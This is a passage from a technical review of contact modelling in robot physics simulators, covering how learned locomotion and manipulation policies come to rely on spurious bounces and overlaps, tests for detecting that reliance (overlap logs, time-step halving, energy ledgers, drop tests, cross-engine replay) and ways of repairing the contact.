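Acosta and colleagues also studied landings of the Cassie robot, replaying the measured motor torques in simulation and comparing 50 ms of simulated and measured motion around each impact. The best-fitting contacts were much softer than the cube's, possibly because of the rubber pads on Cassie's feet and the robot's overall flexibility. MuJoCo's average error was lower than Drake's, though the two models of the robot were not identical. The fitted MuJoCo contact was also heavily damped, with a damping ratio of about 3.4, so a passive body would keep only about 2% of its landing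 speed.

However, the landings do not determine the contact settings. MuJoCo's error barely changed with stiffness, and Drake matched the data about equally well along a band of stiffness and dissipation values. Acosta and colleagues see this as good news because users don't need to identify contact settings precisely. It is less reassuring for training, because a 50 ms recording can't show which of these settings would let a policy gain energy over thousands of steps.

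Later measurements confirm that bounces are hard to simulate accurately. For *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded real objects with motion capture, measured their friction and restitution, and entered the values into Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton, leaving other settings at their defaults. In several sliding tests, the best engine was closer to the average real trial than a typical real trial was. For a rubber ball bouncing on wood, with a measured restitution of 0.58, the best engine's error was 15.6 times the typical spread between real trials, and the other two engines' errors were more than 22 times that spread. Newton used MuJoCo's solver but doesn't pass restitution to it, so the measured value probably never affected Newton's simulated ball.

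Their test with a Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging metal balls, is harder to interpret. In the real cradle, the last ball took up about 93% of the first ball's momentum. In Isaac Sim it took up only about a fifth of that, and in Newton about a quarter. Wang and colleagues list a restitution of 0.20 between the balls in a prompt written for video models. At that value, each collision would pass on 60% of the speed, and four in a row would pass on only 13%. The real result needs a restitution of about 0.96. If the engines were given 0.20, that input would explain much of the error.

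Fitting contact settings to real data helps when a material can't be measured directly. In *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026), fitted settings brought MuJoCo much closer to recordings of one real cube hitting another, though a gap remained. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) reports that searching over 120 candidate settings for a robot grasping a sponge cut the error in the position of the sponge's centre from 35 mm to 21 mm. The data came from one real episode, and the centre's position doesn't show whether the simulated sponge deforms correctly.

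A fitted model may also fail to predict new conditions. In *Simulating Robotic Locomotion in Sand* (2026), MuJoCo's soft contact could be tuned until the robot's motion looked like motion recorded on real sand, but because the model needed that tuning, it could not predict the walking speed in advance.

In *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (2025), a moderate overlap between the simulated robot and the ground caused no problem when the controller ran on real legged robots. The controller uses MuJoCo to plan ahead while the robot moves. The default contacts slipped and produced jerky commands, so the team made friction much harder but left the overlap in place. The harder friction doubled the computing time per planning iteration.

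A learned policy has far more opportunity to find and exploit an error. *The Open Ant* (2026), a paper on a small robot for learning research, describes an earlier policy that learned rapid, jerky leg motions, which moved the robot forward in simulation but not on hardware. The team changed solref and solimp so that these motions no longer made the simulated robot slide.

Some designers want the ground to be soft. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied the time constant of the foot contacts from 0.02 to 0.4 seconds during training so that a humanoid would learn to cope with ground that gives way. At 0.4 seconds, a foot would rest about 8 cm deep if only its own setting applied, and about 2 cm deep if MuJoCo averaged that setting equally with a default floor's. A policy trained over this range can't rely on any one softness.

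### Passing through obstacles on purpose

Overlap can also help a policy learn a task that it would never solve by trial and error. A robot dog that meets a wall higher than itself usually just bumps into it, so training has no partial success to reinforce. Zhuang, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Parkour Learning*, first let the robot walk through the obstacles at a cost. They placed test points throughout its body and subtracted this penalty from the reward at every time step:

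$$\text{penalty} = v\,(c_1 N + c_2 D).$$

Here $N$ is the number of test points inside an obstacle, $D$ is the sum of their depths, $v$ is the forward speed, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed weights. Without the speed factor, a robot could reduce its total penalty by sprinting through a wall, because it would spend fewer time steps inside. Multiplying by $v$ makes each step's penalty proportional to the distance covered in that step, so the total depends on the robot's path and not on its speed.

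The obstacles became more difficult for robots that kept the penalty small and easier for the others. For climbing, each adjustment changed the obstacle height by 1.25 cm, within a range of 20 to 45 cm. Once this stage had nearly converged, Zhuang and colleagues made the obstacles solid and continued training without the penalty.

In simulation, policies trained first with penetrable obstacles and then with solid ones succeeded in 95% of climbs and 82% of leaps over gaps. Policies trained only with solid obstacles failed every climb and leap. The difference was smaller for crawling under a barrier (100% against 93%) and squeezing through a slit (100% against 86%). Zhuang and colleagues then trained a single camera-based policy to imitate the separate skills, and it worked on real quadruped robots of two different models.

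Unlike the overlap that policies exploit, this one does not throw the robot forward, because the robot can walk through the obstacle. The second stage also removes any habit that depends on passing through obstacles. Schwarke and colleagues applied the same principle when they smoothed the floor and then hardened it during training.

*Humanoid Parkour Learning* (2024) describes a similar penalty with the opposite purpose. Humanoids tended to step on the edge of a gap, where a small motor error would make a real robot fall. The designers added virtual obstacles there and penalised body points that entered them, which taught the robot to step a safe distance from the edge.

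### When a bounce counts as spurious

A simulated bounce is spurious if it is larger than the real surfaces would produce, or if it changes with the time step. Soft contact does not by itself cause either problem. Simulated rubber feet may bounce only as much as real ones, and a soft floor that absorbs the landing returns no energy for a controller to exploit.

Checking the first condition requires a measurement. With a restitution of 0.125, the acrylic cube would rebound about 1.6 mm after falling flat from 10 cm, whereas a simple block in MuJoCo with the fitted settings would rise about a centimetre. This error comes from the settings, so a shorter time step would not remove it. The lightly damped spring under the jumping quadruped has the same problem if the floor is meant to be concrete, because it returns almost all the energy of a landing however short the time step.

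The second condition catches errors that no measurement of the material can explain. The contact model fitted to Cassie hardly bounces at the short time steps used for the fit. With the same stiffness and damping entered in MuJoCo's direct format, and the default integrator running at a 10 ms step, the damper would reverse the body's velocity within one step, and the body would leave the ground at about 1.5 times its landing speed. The rubber's properties are the same in both cases, so the extra speed must come from the numerical integration.

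Restitution depends on the shape of the bodies, the landing speed and whatever is attached behind the contact, as well as on the two materials. A useful measurement therefore tests the actual foot on the actual floor, at the speeds the robot reaches. It also needs more than one landing, because in a simulator the rebound can depend on where the foot was at the last collision check. *GPUSimBench* (2026) applies this idea to a ball that hits an array of cubes, comparing the distribution of final positions over many real and simulated trials.

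The rule covers only excess bounce. Drake and Bullet returned too little energy from the cube's impacts, which makes their predictions wrong but gives a policy no extra energy to exploit. A peg that slides into a hole because the walls yield doesn't bounce, so finding that error requires a limit on overlap or a replay with hard contact.

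## How can one tell that a controller depends on a contact error, and what removes it?

A controller depends on a contact error if it would do worse with realistic contacts. Engineers can't tell this from its reward, but they have five tests for it. The easiest needs only a log, and the hardest needs a second simulator.

The 3 kg block landing at 2 m/s on three versions of the 12,000 N/m spring floor shows what each test detects and misses. The "coarse" floor has no damper and a 20 ms time step, so numerical integration can add energy. The "trampoline" floor has a 2 ms step and the weak damping that Schwarke and colleagues used, 3 N·s/m on approach only. The "damped" floor has a 2 ms step and critical damping of 380 N·s/m.

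| Reading | Coarse floor | Trampoline floor | Damped floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest overlap | 40 mm | 31 mm | 12 mm |
| Peak normal force, in body weights | 16 | 13 | 26 |
| Net work by the floor over one touch | +3.2 J | −0.15 J | −5.9 J |
| The same with half the time step | +0.3 J | −0.15 J | −5.9 J |
| Rebound after a 20.4 cm drop | 13 to 31 cm | 19.9 cm | about 4 mm |

The figures exclude gravity during contact. Except in the last row, the coarse floor's figures are for a block that was just above the surface at the last check before contact.

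### Logging overlap and force

Most engines can report the depth and normal force of every contact. In their drop test, Borse and colleagues recorded the depth of all contact pairs at every step and published the mean and the spread. For a controller, the maximum depth is more useful, because a few deep contacts can have little effect on the mean when most contacts are shallow.

The log has to cover every physics step, because the false contacts that Zhou and colleagues traced lasted a single 4 ms step, and a log written once per motor command would miss most of them. Fully recording states and contacts increased their running time in MuJoCo by 23%, which is acceptable for test runs but a significant slowdown for training.

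A deep contact is a useful warning of a simulator error, but it proves little. On RoboDojo, one of the benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues audited, people reviewed events that an automatic detector had flagged. Only 8 of the 62 events with contacts shallower than 3 mm were real simulator errors, compared with 24 of the 38 with deeper contacts.

Peak force is harder to interpret, because a sound gait can also produce a high peak. Over a steady gait, the vertical contact force must average the robot's weight, so a robot that spends 80% of its time in the air needs an average of five times its weight while it is on the ground. In the table, the damped floor has the highest peak, because a damper pushes hardest at first touch, and the trampoline floor has the lowest. An engineer who looked only for force spikes would wrongly suspect the damped floor.

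A check on overlap would flag the trampoline, where the block sinks 31 mm, but a stiffer trampoline would pass that check too. With ten times the stiffness and the same damping, the block sinks only 10 mm, less than on the damped floor, but bounces at least as high as before.

### Halving the time step

Errors caused by the time step get smaller when the step is shortened. An engineer can look for them by rerunning the trained controller with half the step and twice as many steps per motor command, which keeps the control rate the same, and comparing speed and reward with the original run. On the coarse floor, the shorter step cuts the energy the block gains in one touch from 3.2 J to 0.3 J, so a gait that relied on this energy would slow down.

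Averages over many episodes are safer to compare than individual moments. *CENIC* (Kurtz and Castro, 2025) simulated a ball dropped on a table with time steps of 1 ms and 5 ms. The ball's height was similar in both runs, but its velocity briefly differed greatly between them at impact.

This test misses any error that is part of the contact model. The trampoline floor returns the same energy at a 1 ms step as at 2 ms. Kurtz and Castro likewise note that sliding objects hover in MuJoCo's kind of soft contact, at a height that depends partly on the damping, and that the hovering does not vanish as the step shrinks. In MuJoCo, a difference between the results at two step sizes may also reflect a stiffer floor, if refsafe had set the time constant at the larger step.

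A loss of performance doesn't prove a contact error either. *Learning with Muscles* (2022) trained a simulated arm to reach for points with simulation time steps of 5 ms and 1 ms, always with 10 ms between motor commands. The version driven by simulated muscles learned about equally well at both time steps, apart from one unlucky run. The version driven by torques did much worse at the shorter one. The paper describes this result as surprising and numerical instability as an unlikely cause. The arms were trained separately at each time step, so the difference may come from the learning rather than a simulator error.

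### An energy ledger

Over a complete touch, from first contact to last, a passive floor can't give out more energy than it took in. An energy ledger checks this by working out what the floor contributed:

$$W_{\text{floor}} = \Delta E - W_{\text{motors}} + D.$$

Here $\Delta E$ is the change in the robot's kinetic and gravitational energy and in any energy stored in its own springs. $W_{\text{motors}}$ is the work the motors did, and $D$ is the energy lost to friction and damping in the joints. If $W_{\text{floor}}$ is positive, the contact has created energy.

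Adding up the work of the contact force step by step gives the same number, but only with the right choice of velocity. On the coarse floor, the engine pushes the block twice. The first impulse, 9.6 N·s, changes the velocity from 2 m/s down to 1.2 m/s up. The second, 3.84 N·s, raises the upward speed to 2.48 m/s. Multiplying each impulse by the average of the velocities before and after it gives −3.84 J and +7.07 J, for a total of +3.2 J, which matches the gain in kinetic energy. Using only the velocity after each push would give +21 J. Using only the velocity before it would give −14.6 J, wrongly suggesting that the floor absorbs energy when it creates it.

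The sum over impulses is incomplete in engines that clear an overlap by shifting positions. When PhysX lifts a 3 kg body by 8 mm this way, for example, the body gains 0.24 J of potential energy that the sum does not include. The formula with $\Delta E$ includes this energy because it uses the body's actual height.

The ledger's precision also needs checking. While the robot is in the air, $W_{\text{floor}}$ should be zero, and any other value is an error in the integration or the bookkeeping. A passive object gives a cleaner check. Kurtz and Castro let a 0.1 kg ball bounce 11 times on a contact with no damping and measured how much energy it had lost after ten seconds. Wang and colleagues measured a pendulum's energy at the top of its swing, where it is momentarily still and its energy depends only on its height. A negative score on their scale means the simulated pendulum gained energy.

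The trampoline floor passes the ledger check. It absorbs 6 J from the block and returns 5.85 J, so its net work is negative, as it should be for a passive floor. Recording the absorbed and returned energy separately makes the ledger more informative, but an engineer has to measure the real floor to judge whether the returned share is too large.

### Dropping a test mass

An engineer films the robot's foot, or a block with a similar effective mass, falling onto the real floor with the motors off. The engineer then repeats the drop in the simulator, using the exact contact settings and time step from training, and compares the rebounds.

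A block that falls 20.4 cm lands at 2 m/s. If the real contact had the restitution of 0.125 that Acosta and colleagues list for their acrylic cube on wood, the block would rebound about 3 mm. It rebounds about 3 mm on the damped floor too, but 19.9 cm on the trampoline floor. *PhysCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that build simulated scenes, automatically checks that a ball dropped on a trampoline first rebounds to between 60% and 95% of its starting height. The block on the trampoline floor rebounds to nearly 98% of its starting height, which is above the range allowed even for a trampoline.

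The drops also have to start from different heights. On the coarse floor, ten drops from heights spaced 4 mm apart cover the whole range of rebounds. At a 2 ms step, a total spread of 4 mm is enough.

The drop test only catches errors that a falling mass triggers. Zhou and colleagues placed a can at different depths in the floor of a basket in PhysX, using the settings of their main benchmark. The can came out at 0.04 m/s from a depth of 10 mm and at 4.2 m/s from 20 mm. A gentle drop would not have pushed the can deep enough to cause the faster ejection.

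They also ran 13 small scenes without a robot, in which no body should move much faster than free fall allows. PhysX failed one. A heavy cube landed on a light one, the two overlapped by 32 mm, and the light cube flew off at 63 m/s, nearly five times the highest speed free fall could produce. MuJoCo passed all 13 scenes, as did Rigid IPC, a simulator that guarantees no overlap at the end of a step. Dropping either cube alone on the floor might well not have revealed the error.

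An energy ledger that runs during the task can catch such cases. In one episode that Zhou and colleagues traced, a can drifting at 0.2 m/s gained 2.4 J while no part of the robot was touching it. The drop test catches a floor that returns too much energy, and the ledger catches created energy wherever the robot encounters it, so the two are the most useful pair.

### Replaying the controller elsewhere

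The most direct test is to run the trained controller with a different contact model. Suppose a 3 kg hopping robot's legs add 0.15 J at each landing. This is enough to keep it hopping 20 cm high on the trampoline floor, but on a floor without bounce its next hop reaches only 5 mm. This test measures how much the controller depends on the contact error, without requiring a theory of where the error comes from.

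Testing a policy in a second engine changes much more than how contact is modeled. *Walk the PLANC* (2026) ran its humanoid walking policies in a separate MuJoCo model, with its own dynamics, contact settings and motor responses, before trying them on hardware. The policies crossed a long course of stairs and stepping stones. This kind of success is good evidence that a gait doesn't depend on one engine's quirks, unless the two engines share them, as Genesis and MuJoCo may.

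Replaying a policy in a different simulator can expose failures that don't appear in the one it was trained in. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) trained policies inside neural networks that had learned to imitate recordings of a walking robot. In these learned simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall. In a physics engine, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. The replay alone didn't explain this difference. The recordings contained no falls, so the networks had not learned to predict them. The policies had also moved into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a working policy.

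A controller may fail when replayed in another engine even if it was not exploiting a contact error. In *SKooP* (2026), a legged robot trained in Isaac Gym failed in MuJoCo because of a motor setting, not floor contact. By default, Isaac Gym gives the motors no rotor inertia, which is the resistance of their spinning parts to acceleration. The robot failed in MuJoCo with the same zero value. With a rotor inertia of 0.005 kg·m², none of the reported runs failed, although the robot turned less accurately than in Isaac Gym.

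In *Around the World* (2026), a 270 g quadruped with lower leg links weighing about a gram failed outright in Isaac Gym with direct torque commands and a 2 ms step. The paper attributes this to how the engine holds a torque across several solver iterations, which interacts with contact differently from MuJoCo's single 1 ms step. Someone who had trained the controller in MuJoCo and replayed it in Isaac Gym as a test would have blamed the controller for a fault in the test.

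Two checks make a failure easier to interpret. *Around the World* fed the same recorded joint and body states through each engine's observation code and confirmed that the results matched, which rules out a swapped joint or a wrong angle convention. The other check is to replay a controller that already works on the real robot. If the simulated robot falls under that controller too, the replay environment is at fault.

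The cleanest test is to change only the contact. Zhou and colleagues replayed recorded episodes exactly, with the same motor commands, but limited the push-out speed starting 0.1 seconds before the first false contact. Of 21 failed attempts to put a can in a basket, 18 then succeeded. Applying the limit from the start also rescued two failures that had no false contact, so the timing mattered. They also applied a brief limit to 133 episodes without false contacts, and no outcome changed.

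Tests with fixed commands suit a robot arm better than a walking robot, which would soon fall without feedback. A walking controller has to keep reacting to the simulation while the engineer changes the contact in small steps. If the robot slows down steadily as the bounce shrinks, with everything else unchanged, that is much stronger evidence that the gait depends on the bounce than one fall in a different physics engine. A single replay needs a control for comparison, such as the smoothed-floor policies that Schwarke and colleagues ran on their hard floor.

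### Repairing the contact

After a contact error is fixed, the controller still has to be retrained on the new floor and tested again. Each fix also has drawbacks, and some make a different contact error worse.

The best repair is to remove the cause, if someone can find it. After Zhou and colleagues corrected the PhysX threshold behind the false contacts, one policy's successes on five tasks with thin-walled containers or stacked bowls rose from 89 to 98 out of 100, and the episodes with a false contact fell from 12 to none. A second policy went from 269 to 290 successes out of 300. On 39 other tasks, the first policy succeeded 719 times out of 780, compared with 721 before, so the repair did not noticeably reduce its success there. Both policies were already trained, and the false contacts had mostly hurt their performance.

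Capping the push-out speed limits the effect of the contact error without removing it. A cap of 0.1 m/s kept every can in the basket, but with a cap of 1 m/s the can still flew out in 65% of the 300 test poses. Making the can ten times heavier or using more solver iterations helped little. In both cases the can still flew out in 90% of the poses, and the extra iterations nearly doubled its median exit speed to 16.8 m/s.

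When a 1 m/s cap stayed on for whole episodes, one policy's success rate at placing an object in a basket fell from 90% to 50%, probably because the cap also weakened contacts that the task needed. Applying the cap only to the ejected object, for a fraction of a second around the false contact, avoided this drop but is only practical for re-scoring recorded episodes. A cap also has no effect on a penalty spring, because the spring's rebound doesn't come from a push-out speed.

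**More damping** is the natural fix for the trampoline floor. If the damper works in both directions, raising the coefficient from 3 to about 400 N·s/m lowers the block's restitution to 0.125. If it works only on approach, as in Schwarke and colleagues' contact law, the same restitution takes about 1,400 N·s/m. That damper would remove 96% of the block's speed in one 2 ms step, and a 4 ms step would reverse the block's motion. Schwarke and colleagues also note that the damping term makes the force jump at first touch, removing some of the smoothness that makes soft contacts attractive for gradient-based training.

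**A shorter time constant** makes a MuJoCo contact shallower, but it also pushes overlapping bodies apart harder. At a 2 ms step, the safeguard allows a time constant as short as 4 ms, and the block that sinks 15 mm with the default settings then sinks at most 4 mm. In the can test, run at a 4 ms step, shortening the time constant from 20 ms to the limit of 8 ms raised the median exit speed from 0.56 to 1.99 m/s. With the safeguard off, time constants of 4 ms and 1 ms made the simulation diverge. Similarly, Bullet pushed a can out of a 20 mm overlap at about 1 m/s by default and at 10 m/s after Zhou and colleagues raised its error correction to 0.8. A shorter time constant is therefore safest with a shorter step.

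**Smaller steps** reduce created energy quickly, since the limit on the gain shrinks with the square of the step, but every halving doubles the number of steps. CENIC, the integrator by Kurtz and Castro, shortens the step only when it has to. In its simpler form, it computes each step once as a whole and once as two halves, compares the resulting positions, and sets the next step to

$$h_{\text{new}} = h\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{e}\right)^{1/p},$$

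where $e$ is the difference (here an error, not a restitution), $\varepsilon$ is the error that the user allows, and $p$ is 2 for this method. If the difference is four times the allowance, the step halves. In effect, the engine runs the halving test on itself all the time.

Kurtz and Castro leave velocities out of the comparison, because their jump at each impact would otherwise force tiny steps. This made simulations with many contacts more than ten times faster. CENIC simulated two arms emptying a bin onto a wire dish rack at over three times real time. That is fast for such accuracy but far slower than the thousands of parallel copies used in training, so CENIC is better suited to checking a finished policy. It also can't fix the trampoline floor, because solving that model more accurately still gives the wrong bounce.

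For gradient-based training, *DiffContact* (2026) softens contact only in the gradient, as DiffMJX does. Using one simulated robot per update, it trained walking policies that worked on hardware without further training.

### Rewards against impact and overlap

Designers can also leave the contact model unchanged and use rewards to discourage hard landings. *Olaf* (2025), on a walking robot built as an animated character, added a reward for softer footfalls because the steps were loud. On the real robot, the mean sound level over five minutes dropped by 13.5 decibels, to about a twentieth of the sound power, and the robot followed its reference motion nearly as well as before. When *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) removed the reward terms for foot height or against stumbling, a humanoid stepped faster and its contact forces spiked.

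*QuietWalk* (2026) penalises the sum of the squared normal forces at the two feet. The penalty's weight starts small and then grows, so that the robot learns to walk first. The forces come from a separate trained estimator instead of the simulator's contact solver, and the estimator stays fixed while the policy trains. This should make it harder for the policy to exploit errors in the solver's forces.

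None of these measurements shows that a policy stopped using a false bounce, and the worked example suggests that a force penalty could easily fail to stop it. The squared force summed over one touch is about 3,600 N²·s on the trampoline floor and 2,800 N²·s on the damped floor. The penalties differ by only about a quarter, although the trampoline floor returns nearly all of the landing energy and the damped floor almost none. A policy could accept the slightly larger penalty to hop with very little energy of its own. A term based on the ledger would address the bounce directly by penalizing energy returned beyond what the real floor would give.

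Penalising overlap is a more direct remedy when one part sinks into another, as in the peg insertions of Tang and colleagues. Randomising contact settings during training, as in *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removes a controller's reliance on a false bounce only if some of the sampled floors don't bounce.
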